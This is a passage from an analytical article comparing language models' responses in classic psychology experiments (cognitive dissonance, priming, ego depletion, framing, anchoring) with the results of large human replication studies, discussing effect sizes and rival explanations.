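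This makes the direction of the six mismatches the most important detail missing from the abstract. A model can depart from a null human result by showing the original effect, which would support the literature account. It can also show the reverse effect, which no paper reported, or a difference too small to matter that is statistically significant because the answers hardly vary or are so numerous. The last possibility is especially likely for plain prompts. If low variance makes almost every difference significant, a model will rarely produce the null result needed to match an effect that failed to replicate, which could explain the 0 of 7.

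Wong and Maier also do not say which studies they used, how many answers they collected, or whether the percentages come from one model or combine several. They report that 52.9% of studies replicated in people, which fits 9 of 17, but their comparisons with models cover 16 studies with personas and 13 without. Some studies may have dropped out because the answers were identical. If so, the pilot excludes the cases that Saynova and colleagues counted as correct predictions of failure, which would account for part of the difference between the two papers.

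Even with the directions known, the numbers would be small. If the six matches had fallen at random among the 16 studies, at least five would have landed on replicated effects about one time in eight. GPT-3.5 showed the original finding in one of its three mismatches on failed effects. At that rate, only two of the pilot's six mismatches on failed effects would show the original finding. If all six did, the models would have shown the original finding for six of the seven failed effects, far more than any model in the earlier reruns except GPT-4o.

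## Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o and in 39 laboratories

Each of the failed effects in the Many Labs 2 reruns came from one small original study. By contrast, about a hundred published experiments supported the effect of free choice on cognitive dissonance, and it appeared in most psychology textbooks, before a large replication failed to find it. A year later, another team reported the same effect in GPT-4o.

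In a theory published in 1957, Leon Festinger described cognitive dissonance as the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with each other or with what they have done. People try to relieve it, and if they can't undo an action, they may change their opinion to fit it. Festinger's example was a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous and starts to doubt the evidence instead of quitting.

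The standard test of cognitive dissonance is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to act against their own views and then measure those views. In the 1959 original, participants did a dull task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next person it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger's explanation was that $20 is enough reason to lie, but people paid $1 lack that reason and so come to think the task wasn't so bad.

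Later researchers varied participants' sense of choice instead of their payment. Participants write a short essay for a position they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researchers remind some of them that taking part is voluntary (high choice) and tell the others to write it (low choice). People in the low-choice group can attribute the essay to the instruction, so the theory predicts that their attitudes change less. Early dissonance researchers came to see choice as necessary for attitude change, according to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching resource on open research.

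The published studies found large effects in small samples. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus wrote essays in three groups of ten. Those who wrote in favour of the ban under high choice changed their attitudes most (d = 2.40). Two meta-analyses put the average effect for induced compliance at 0.81 and 0.51. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 experiments that combined an essay with a choice manipulation. They had a median of 13.5 people per condition, and none was preregistered. With 14 people per group, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the observed d is about 0.78 or more, so publication bias could turn a much smaller true effect into an average close to 0.8.

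### The replication with people

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, in a Registered Report titled *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Most participants wrote about a proposed rise in tuition fees, which they usually opposed. Two laboratories needed other topics, and one chose classes at 6 a.m.

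The students fell into three conditions:

- 1,891 wrote an essay in favour of the proposal under high choice.
- 1,725 wrote the same kind of essay under low choice.
- 1,282 wrote a neutral essay under high choice, suggesting other subjects for a university committee to look into.

In 37 of the laboratories, students had also rated the proposal on a nine-point scale at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's attitude had changed.

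Vaidis and colleagues call this a constructive replication because they deliberately improved on the 1983 design. They changed the topic, swapped an essay in line with students' views for the neutral one, and did not restrict the sample to opponents of the proposal. The choice effect therefore failed to replicate in a slightly looser sense than the failed effects in Many Labs 2.

Attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice conditions. Students who wrote for the proposal in either condition were less negative about it than those who wrote the neutral essay. Both results held when the researchers changed the rules for excluding data or measured attitudes differently.

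The sample was large enough to put an upper limit on the choice effect. Sleegers and colleagues report 3,822 people in the analysis, or about 1,270 per condition. With groups of that size, a d of about 0.08 would be significant, so the observed effect must have been smaller. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect under the conditions of the study is unlikely to be above about 0.15. Differences between laboratories would widen these limits a little, but they would still exclude the published averages.

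Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay effect tends to support the core of the theory. The effect has other possible explanations, though. For example, people can persuade themselves by thinking up arguments for a position, without feeling any discomfort. Researchers had used choice to distinguish dissonance from such explanations, but choice made no detectable difference.

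### Did the low-choice students feel they had no choice?

The main objection is that students in the low-choice condition did not feel they had little choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, pointed out that these students rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale on average. If they felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and attitudes in the two groups would then have changed by similar amounts.

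Pauer, Linne and Erb made a related argument in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024). Modern consent forms stress that participation is voluntary, so an instruction in a laboratory may no longer feel like an order. They reanalysed the replication data and found that people who felt freer had changed their attitudes more after writing for the proposal.

Sleegers and colleagues replied that the manipulation did work in one sense, since students in the high-choice condition reported more freedom. They also compared their ratings with those from 61 earlier studies. Their low-choice ratings were indeed higher than usual, but nine of the earlier studies had even higher ones, and the researchers in all nine had interpreted their results as support for the theory. The reanalysis shows only a correlation, which could arise because people with strong views about fees both feel less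 free when writing against those views and are harder to persuade. The theory does not explain why the relationship ran the other way in the neutral-essay group.

Critics suggested other causes, such as a short unrelated task before the essay and stress from the COVID-19 pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues answered that the effect would hardly ever occur in daily life if a brief task were enough to remove it, and that pandemic stress should have removed the essay effect as well.

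The objection about perceived choice remains the most serious because nobody has established how little choice people must feel before their attitudes stop changing. The replication is strong evidence that reminding people they have a choice adds little to an ordinary laboratory instruction, but it does not show what would happen if researchers firmly ordered them to write.

### GPT-4o writes about Vladimir Putin

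In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of the experiment through the ChatGPT website in October 2024. The preprint describes attitude change after such essays as well replicated. It cites the commentary by Pauer and colleagues for the importance of choice, but its main reference list omits the replication.

The researchers asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words on whether Putin is a good or a bad leader, and then asked for its own view of him. In the control condition, the essay was about the normal distribution. The researchers did not ask the model to play a person with a given age or background, as studies with simulated participants usually do.

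After the essay, the researchers introduced the next task as unrelated and told the model to ignore the essay task and answer from its broad knowledge. It then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another. GPT-4o's ratings varied from day to day and between accounts, so the researchers always ran one conversation from each condition on the same day and account.

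They standardised the four ratings and combined them into one score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations. The first study had 50 conversations per condition, all with the offer of choice. Compared with the control, the score was higher after a pro-Putin essay (d = 2.16) and lower after an anti-Putin essay (d = 1.80).

The second study used 900 conversations and added a no-choice version. In the choice version, GPT-4o read that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that the researchers already had enough of one kind and needed the other. In the no-choice version, it read that it must write a particular essay, followed by a sentence beginning "I insist". The table gives the average scores.

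| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Anti-Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Writing the essay without any choice produced about three quarters of the gap seen under the illusion of choice. The gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin conditions was 1.76 (0.846 + 0.913) with no choice and 2.32 (1.241 + 1.081) with choice.

Lehr and colleagues also compared choice with no choice directly, and found d = 0.98 for pro-Putin essays and d = 0.25 for anti-Putin ones. The difference between these figures is misleading because the choice wording slightly raised ratings of Putin even in the control condition, where the only choice was what to write about the normal distribution. Once the control scores are subtracted, choice adds about 0.29 to the shift after a pro-Putin essay and 0.27 after an anti-Putin one.

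The result is more credible because the choice effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality and positivity of all 600 essays about Putin, as rated by Anthropic's Claude 3.5. They had also predicted that choice would make no difference, which suggests that they did not tune the prompts until the effect appeared. *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports Lehr saying that they almost left it out because it seemed too far-fetched. Some of the evidence is weaker, however. GPT-4o's written answers sometimes disagreed with its numbers, and with the numbers alone the direct comparison for anti-Putin essays was not significant (P = 0.069).

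### The sizes side by side

| Contrast | Earlier human studies | 39 laboratories | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice against no choice, same essay | d = 0.51 and 0.81 on average for induced compliance; 2.40 in 1983 | Not significant, d below about 0.08 | d = 0.98 (pro), 0.25 (anti) |
| Essay against unrelated essay, with choice | Attitudes move towards the essay | Significant shift towards the essay | d = 2.75 (pro), 1.83 (anti) |
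| Essay against unrelated essay, no choice | Little or no change expected | Also a shift towards the essay | d = 2.01 (pro), 1.37 (anti) |

Lehr and colleagues say that GPT-4o's effect sizes are larger than those found in studies of people. They are large partly because the model's answers vary little, as with the scarf and the coat. The shifts in scale points are more modest. When the prompt was worded as a choice, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*.

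The spread of human answers gives a rough way to convert these shifts into effect sizes. In the side-effects question of Many Labs 2, people's answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.82. With that spread, the 1.5-point difference between the two essay conditions is a d of about 0.8, or about 0.4 for each essay against the control. The choice wording accounts for about 17% of the gap after a pro-Putin essay, or a quarter to a third of a point. That is a d of roughly 0.14 to 0.19, close to the largest effect that the 39 laboratories' results don't rule out.

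The essay's effect on GPT-4o matched the large replication in direction, and the effect of choice matched the older literature. Lehr and colleagues thought GPT-4o's large shift without choice was atypical of people and suggested that it might come from a process unrelated to human psychology. But the students in the 39 laboratories also changed their attitudes under low choice.

### The objection about the context window

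A model's context window is the text it can use to produce its next word, including everything earlier in the conversation. An essay praising Putin in that window makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accepted that this could explain the essay's effect but argued that it could not explain the effect of choice, because a carry-over of positive or negative tone should not depend on whether the model chose the essay.

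In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that the context window is not a rival explanation, because everything a model produces depends on the text in its window, including the sentence that offers a choice. Small changes in wording or formatting can alter a model's output in ways that people find unintuitive, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the choice effect is different.

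Cummins and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o had to write the essay itself. Dissonance comes from a person's own act, so an essay by someone else should not cause it. They repeated the first Putin study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. They used the chat website first, then the model's programming interface, and finally a single message containing the whole conversation. In every case, ratings of Putin moved towards the essay's position, whoever had written it.

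This is good evidence that the essay effect does not require dissonance. It is weaker evidence about choice, because the first Putin study had no condition without a choice. Cummins and colleagues showed that the shift does not require the model to have written the essay, but they did not show that offering a choice has as much effect when the user writes it.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated the model as a person. They point out that they had described its behaviour as mimicry and denied that it showed sentience. They also present new data which, they write, invalidate the evidence from the three experiments. To save the dissonance interpretation, such data would have to show that choice matters more when the model writes the essay itself. A somewhat larger shift for its own essays would not be enough, since a model trained on conversations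 may give its own earlier replies more weight for other reasons.

### A model without the effect

Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, did not show the classic pattern by itself. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) recreated the dull-task experiment with simulated participants, raising the payments to $5 and $200. It compared the plain model, as a baseline, with versions prompted to follow the reasoning steps of a psychological theory. The table gives average ratings of the task, from −5 to +5, with 50 simulations per condition.

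| Condition | People in 1959 | Plain Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 with Festinger's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Large payment | −0.05 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| Control | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The plain model rated the task higher after agreeing to call it enjoyable, and the size of the payment made no clear difference. The 39 laboratories similarly found an effect of writing the essay but not of the justification for writing it. The resemblance may be superficial, because the prompt for both paid conditions included the words "enjoyable and interesting", which could have raised the ratings by themselves.

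The researchers kept revising the set-up of the version built on Festinger's theory until it showed the published pattern. In early runs, simulated participants treated turning the pegs as a meditation exercise, or lied out of sympathy for a stressed experimenter. The researchers then added memories that the task was tedious and that $5 was very little money. They report all this openly and regard the tuning as part of their method. Their results show that prompts can make a model act out the theory, but not that the model already had the tendency.

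### Which account fits

The prompt account best explains the essay effect in GPT-4o. The essay shifted the ratings even when the user had written it, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of the writer's motives. The behaviour account also predicts a shift, since people show one. The literature account fits less well, because papers and textbooks taught that attitudes hardly change without choice, but GPT-4o's changed a great deal without it.

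The literature account explains the choice effect better than the behaviour account does. GPT-4o showed a difference that published studies report but that nearly 5,000 people in the replication did not show. The replication appeared in February 2024, eight months before the Putin studies, so any mention of it in the training text would have been small compared with six decades of work on dissonance. The prompt also resembled published materials. Human participants in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* read that the researchers already had enough essays on one side and would like them to "freely write" one for the other.

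Prompt wording remains a strong alternative explanation here, because the two versions differed in more than whether the model had a choice. One explained why the researchers wanted a particular essay and left the model room to decline, and the other used the words "must" and "insist". Any of these details might change later ratings. The same pattern appeared with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so it is not specific to Putin, but those results do not separate the effect of choice from the effects of the other differences in wording.

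The behaviour account depends on the dispute about the human replication. If Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones are right that the low-choice students still felt free, the 39 laboratories never tested a firm order like the one GPT-4o received. People might also change their attitudes less after being told that they must write something, and the model could have learned this from ordinary text about people who speak under pressure.

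A single experiment on people and models together could test all of this. It would use the tuition-fee essay with three instructions: the reminder of choice and the plain instruction from the 39 laboratories, and a firm order like the one GPT-4o received. Each would need several wordings with the same meaning. For the model, half the conversations would contain an essay supplied by the user. The accounts predict different results:

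| Comparison | Literature account | Behaviour account | Prompt account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice against plain instruction | More change with choice | No clear difference, as in the 39 laboratories | Depends on the wording |
| Choice against firm order | More change with choice | Whatever the new human sample shows | Depends on the wording |
| Own essay against supplied essay | Choice matters only for the model's own essay | Same pattern as people who write or read an essay | Choice wording has a similar effect on both |

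The researchers would have to compare the shifts in scale points and recruit enough people to detect a small effect. The plain instruction is the most useful condition for separating the literature account from the behaviour account, because the human result is known and contradicts the textbooks. Lehr and colleagues did not include it, so their no-choice condition cannot show whether GPT-4o would have responded as the textbooks predict or as the students did.

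## Priming, ego depletion and power posing

GPT-4o could take part in the dissonance experiment much as the students did, because the essay and the ratings are both text. Several other famous effects that failed to replicate involve how fast people walk, how long they persist when tired and how they stand, so the same experiments are harder to run on a language model.

Some of these effects belong to research on priming, in which exposure to one thing changes the response to a later one. Semantic priming affects how quickly people recognise words. In the standard example in *On the psychology of environmental preferences*, people decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word, and they recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "airplane". This effect is robust, and cognitive psychologists use it to study how memory links related concepts. Social priming is the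 bolder claim that a small cue changes behaviour, for example that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. Its best-known examples have mostly failed to replicate.

### The record in people

John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published the walking study in 1996. Students unscrambled sentences and then left through a corridor, where an assistant timed them with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the sentences contained words associated with old age. Those students walked about 13% more slowly, according to *The piranha problem* (2021). The two versions of the experiment had 60 participants in total.

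*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the study with 120 students, timed by hidden infrared sensors. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The margin of error on that difference is roughly ±0.6 seconds, so the result rules out a 13% slowdown (about 0.8 seconds) but not a slight one.

In a second experiment, with 50 students, Doyen and colleagues told five of the ten experimenters to expect students to walk more slowly after reading the old-age words, and the other five to expect them to walk faster. The sensors recorded a slowdown (6.95 seconds against 6.52) only among students whose experimenter expected one. The experimenters knew which students had read the words and may have unintentionally passed on their expectations.

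*The piranha problem* gives a more general reason for doubt. Published studies report large effects on behaviour from hormones, the weather, football results, chance meetings with strangers and many other things. If all of these effects were large and independent, people's behaviour would vary so much that no single influence would stand out. Most must therefore be much smaller than reported, or overlap. Thinking about professors before a general-knowledge quiz is supposed to improve people's scores, but it did not in the nine experiments of *Priming Intelligent Behavior*.

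Money priming is the claim that reminders of money make people more self-reliant and more accepting of the market. In an experiment published in 2013 by Eugene Caruso, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues, 30 people read instructions on a screen, some with a faint picture of banknotes behind the text. Those who saw the money expressed more support for the existing social system (d = 0.80). The first Many Labs project repeated the experiment with about 6,300 people and found almost no effect (d = −0.02).

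Power posing comes from a 2010 study by Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap. They had 42 people hold either expansive or closed postures for two minutes. After the expansive poses, testosterone rose, the stress hormone cortisol fell, and 86% of people accepted a small gamble, compared with 60% after the closed poses. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015 and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking, though participants reported feeling more powerful after the expansive poses. Carney wrote in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real.

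### Ego depletion after a short task and a long one

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. The best-known experiment from Roy Baumeister's group, published in 1998, put 67 hungry students in a room with chocolates and radishes. When the students then worked on unsolvable puzzles, those who had been allowed only radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, while those allowed chocolates kept going for about 19.

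According to Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, a 2016 replication led by Martin Hagger with 2,141 people in 23 laboratories found almost no ego-depletion effect (d = 0.04). Critics objected that its computer task was unusual for the field. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked specialists to choose typical tasks for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). In one version, people crossed out every letter "e" in a text under easy or difficult rules and then tried unsolvable puzzles. In the other, they wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions and then answered questions that needed careful thought.

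Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the ego depletion effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30, the size the team had considered plausible. The team's planned rules excluded 30% of participants, and including everyone gave a significant but tiny effect of d = 0.08. Dang, Barker and colleagues' *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* found d = 0.10 among 1,775 people.

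*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect with a longer task. The depleting task took 30 to 40 minutes, and the effects were 0.31 to 0.35 in 14 laboratories with 2,078 people. Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, considers the question settled in favour of his theory and argues that earlier replications were too short to tire anyone. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, replies that the new study shows ordinary tiredness, which nobody disputed. Both agree that brief tasks have done badly in replications. The claim that failed to replicate is therefore that a few minutes of self-control weaken later self-control, and a test of language models would have to specify the task's length.

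### Why a text model is an odd subject

A language model has no legs, hormones or posture, so when it writes that a character walked slowly, it is only making a prediction about a story. It also does not tire, because its trained parameters stay the same from one word to the next and it has no store of effort to run down. Its answers can still get worse as a conversation grows longer, so an experiment on ego depletion would need a control conversation of equal length with an easy task.

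Reaction time, the usual measure of semantic priming in people, doesn't work for language models, because a model's response time depends mainly on how much text it processes, regardless of how hard the question is. Researchers instead measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

The larger problem is that a model's prime stays in the context window, as the Putin essay did in the dissonance experiment. In human studies, the word disappears after a person reads it, and psychologists test what remains in the mind. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) similarly argues that priming methods do not carry over naturally because language models have no concept of time. Researchers work around this by putting the prime in front of the target, or by training the model further on sentences of one kind and measuring how well it predicts other sentences.

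Some priming is therefore built into language models, so a change in a model's answer is weak evidence of a human-like bias unless it matches the direction and size of the effect found in people and persists when the prompt is reworded.

### Semantic priming in GPT-3

The clearest early test is *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3, now several generations old, a word, then asked whether a string of letters could form a word. The 300 target words came from a large database of semantic priming in people. GPT-3 recognised ordinary words too easily to show a difference, so the researchers put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters.

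The result depended on how the prompt introduced the prime. When the prompt stated that the prime was a word, GPT-3's average confidence in the right answer for four-letter targets rose from 0.56 after an unrelated prime to 0.76 after a related one. When the prime appeared as the answer to an earlier question, confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. When the prime stood alone before the question, confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.74, and for longer words there was no clear difference. People show semantic priming without any introduction to the prime.

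*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tests a related effect with ambiguous words. ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna were more likely to associate "post" with work after reading a sentence in which it meant a job, as people are. This effect is well established in humans, and the models' results are easy to explain because related words occur together in ordinary text. That fits the behaviour account, but GPT-3's failure in one of three formats shows how much the wording matters even for a robust effect.

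### Primes for cooperation

Later studies tested something closer to social priming. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to simulate players in a public goods game. Each of four players receives $20 and decides how much to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the giver, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although everyone gains if all contribute.

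In a 2014 experiment with 100 people, players gave 60% of their money when the researchers called the game the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when they called it the "Taxation Game". The simulated players also gave more in the "Teamwork Game", and the gap was larger than in people. In a five-round version, the gap narrowed from 75% against 30% to 55% against 45%. Sreedhar and colleagues then used a prime from a different game, in which 75 people had read sentences about unity or personal profit. Simulated players gave about 65% after sentences such as "we are family" and 30% after sentences such as "I want to profit".

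Sreedhar and colleagues argue that this transfer shows the model is doing more than repeating one paper, since the sentences came from a study of another game. The prompt account explains the transfer just as well. The sentences appeared in each player's private description, as something the player had read before the game. A model continuing a story about Alice, who has just read "we are family", is likely to make her generous. The game's name is an even more explicit cue, because it tells players what kind of situation they are in.

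The human evidence behind these primes is thin, with one modest experiment for each. *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Belaus, Reyna and Freidin, 2018) reports a failed direct replication of a 2003 study that used a similar prime. In the 2003 study, 56 people rearranged sentences containing words about cooperation or competition, then said how likely they were to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the replication, with 346 Argentine students, the two groups' average intentions to cooperate were 2.65 and 2.78 on a five-point scale (p = .40). The original materials no longer existed, so the team had to rebuild them, which leaves some room for doubt. If people do not respond to such words, a simulated population that responds strongly would mislead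 anyone using it to plan a policy.

### Pictures as primes

In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) showed six models pictures of kind or selfish behaviour while they played a reworded prisoner's dilemma. The experiment used 30 pictures of each kind and 200 rounds for each picture. Five models defected more often after the selfish pictures, and the sixth, Llama 3.2, showed no difference.

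The effect sizes look very large, up to d = 1.97 for Qwen 2.5 VL, but they are based on the spread between pictures, each averaged over 200 rounds. Qwen defected in 30% of rounds after kind pictures and 38% after selfish ones. If each round is treated as one answer, as in an experiment where each person decides once, d is about 0.18.

Pixtral, another of the models, responded more to the presence of a picture than to its content. It defected in 74 of 200 rounds without a picture, 126 after a kind one and 147 after a selfish one. Comparing selfish pictures with no picture would have overstated the effect of selfishness several times over. Asking Qwen and Pixtral to reason step by step removed most of the difference between kind and selfish pictures. Telling models to ignore the image clearly helped only GPT-4o.

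Ong cites Bargh's walking study as one reason to look for such effects in models, but had no human participants for comparison. Other researchers repeated the walking study and the cooperation-word study and did not reproduce either result, so the pictures' influence on these models has no established human counterpart.

### The missing direct tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of elderly priming, money priming or brief ego depletion on a language model. Power posing has no obvious text version, since telling a model that it is standing with its hands on its hips only adds a sentence to its prompt. The priming items in the Many Labs 2 reruns, such as the word "consumers", are the most similar tests with large human samples.

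The study closest to ego depletion used digital twins, which are simulated counterparts of real people. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 1,000 people and their twins wrote about a personal experience that they either could or could not control, then answered questions about their feelings. Fan (2026) repeated the task with 100 twins based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* The table gives the effect of writing about lack of control in points on a seven-point scale.

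| Measure | People | Llama twins | GPT-4.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling less in control | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Fatigue | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Desire for predictability | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The GPT-4.1 twins' fatigue ratings rose nearly five times as much as people's. Their ratings of desire for predictability, which is less closely related to the topic of the writing task, barely changed, while people's changed more. The models may associate helplessness with exhaustion more strongly than people feel exhausted when they are helpless.

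Fan also asked the Llama twins the same questions without any writing. In this condition, they reported as much fatigue as after writing about lack of control, and more than after writing about being in control. The fatigue questions referred to recalling and describing an event, which these twins had not done, so their scores cannot measure the effort of writing. The study also measured reported fatigue, not giving up on a puzzle, so it does not test ego depletion itself.

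Money priming would be the easiest failed effect to test properly. The experiment consists of a picture behind instructions and a short questionnaire, so researchers could show a model that accepts images the same screen that the 6,300 people in Many Labs saw. The literature account predicts more support for the social system when the picture shows banknotes, and the behaviour account predicts no difference. Ong's results with Pixtral show why the control condition would need a neutral picture instead of a blank background.

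### What a model can report about the studies

Stephanie Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, in 2021 to draw out common misconceptions. Several of the questions are about psychology's failed studies. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) lists the answers of LLaMA-7B, a small model now mainly of historical interest, before and after an intervention that shifts its internal activity in directions associated with true statements.

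| Study | Benchmark's answer | LLaMA-7B | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargh, elderly priming | No law, does not replicate | "The priming effect." | "The law." |
| Baumeister, ego depletion | No law, does not replicate | Willpower is limited | No law |
| Cuddy, power posing | No principle, does not replicate | Expansive postures make success more likely | No principle |
| Daryl Bem, seeing the future | Nothing, does not replicate | People can predict the future | Precognition |

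The unmodified model repeated the original claims about ego depletion, power posing and Bem's experiments, although failed replications of all three had been published years earlier. The literature account predicts this if the original papers and their press coverage far outnumbered the corrections. The wording was also leading. The first question was what psychological law Bargh's study had "conclusively established", which presupposes that there was one.

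The intervention often turned LLaMA-7B's answers into denials, some of them false, so a corrected answer doesn't necessarily show that the model had the correct information all along. Asked how sugar affects children, the model first answered that it can cause hyperactivity and, after the intervention, that it has no effect at all. The benchmark's answer is that it may cause cavities. The same tendency could produce a denial that ego depletion establishes any law. The scoring was also lenient, counting "The law." as a true answer about Bargh.

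Current models were trained on far more text about the replication crisis and should do better, but the benchmark's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a correct reply may be recalled from the benchmark. An overall score would also reveal little about the four relevant questions out of 817. The benchmark's answer about Baumeister needs revision too, now that a long task has produced an effect in 14 laboratories. A well-informed answer would distinguish the failed claim about brief tasks from the better-supported one about long tasks.

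Even if a model answered every question about these studies correctly, its behaviour as a participant would still need testing, because answers and behaviour often differed in the *Bias Cascade* experiments. For the effects that failed to replicate, researchers would need to ask a model about each study in one conversation and run it as a participant in another that doesn't name the study.

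## Framing and anchoring, with and without the name of the effect

A model that shows no money priming matches the result of the large replication, but so does a model that shows no human biases at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the same model on effects that hold in people. Framing and anchoring are among the best supported of these, so a model that shows neither fails to reproduce real human biases.

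The literature account and the behaviour account both predict that models will show framing and anchoring effects, so rerunning the classic experiments can't distinguish between them. Bose learned more by varying whether the prompt named the effect and whether the scenario could have appeared in the model's training data.

### How large the two effects are in people

The standard test of framing is the Asian disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants read that an unusual disease will probably kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The loss version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people die for certain, and under the other, there is a one-in-three chance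 that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. In the original study, 72% of people chose the certain option in the gain version and 22% in the loss version.

Cohen's h, the counterpart of d for percentages, is 2 × arcsin √p₁ − 2 × arcsin √p₂. For the famous result, with proportions of 0.72 and 0.22, h is 1.05. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) collects later estimates, which are mostly smaller. Meta-analyses from 1998 and 2018, which cover many framing problems, give d = 0.31 and d = 0.52, while a 2001 experiment by James Druckman found h = 0.97. The effect is real, but its typical size is probably a third to a half of that in the famous result.

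Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move toward a number seen beforehand, even an arbitrary one. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after the low anchor and 45% after the high one.

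The anchoring index is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, here (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman found an index of about 0.49 across a range of questions. Liu and colleagues list the first Many Labs project and two recent meta-analyses as later evidence for anchoring.

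### Naming the experiment in the prompt

Bose ran each experiment in four versions, using either a textbook or an invented scenario and a prompt that either named the effect or presented the task as a routine exercise. The invented scenarios replaced the disease in the framing experiment with a fictional logistics failure, and the general knowledge questions in the anchoring experiment with questions about invented commodities. Bose also ran every version without a persona and with each of two one-sentence personas, one warm and cooperative, the other sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

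Most of the work used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at a temperature of 0.7. Each condition had roughly 120 to 160 usable answers. The table gives the results without a persona, each on the same scale as the human figure beside it. The framing effect is the share of answers that were the certain option in the gain version minus that share in the loss version.

| Effect | People | Textbook, name hidden | Textbook, named | Invented, name hidden | Invented, named |
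|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Anchoring (index) | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 |
| Conformity (rate) | 0.37 | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.392 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Participants in a psychology experiment normally don't know which effect the researchers are testing, so the hidden-name columns are the fair comparison with people. In those columns, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect because it chose the certain option nearly every time under both wordings. GPT-3.5 gave similarly uniform answers in the Many Labs 2 rerun.

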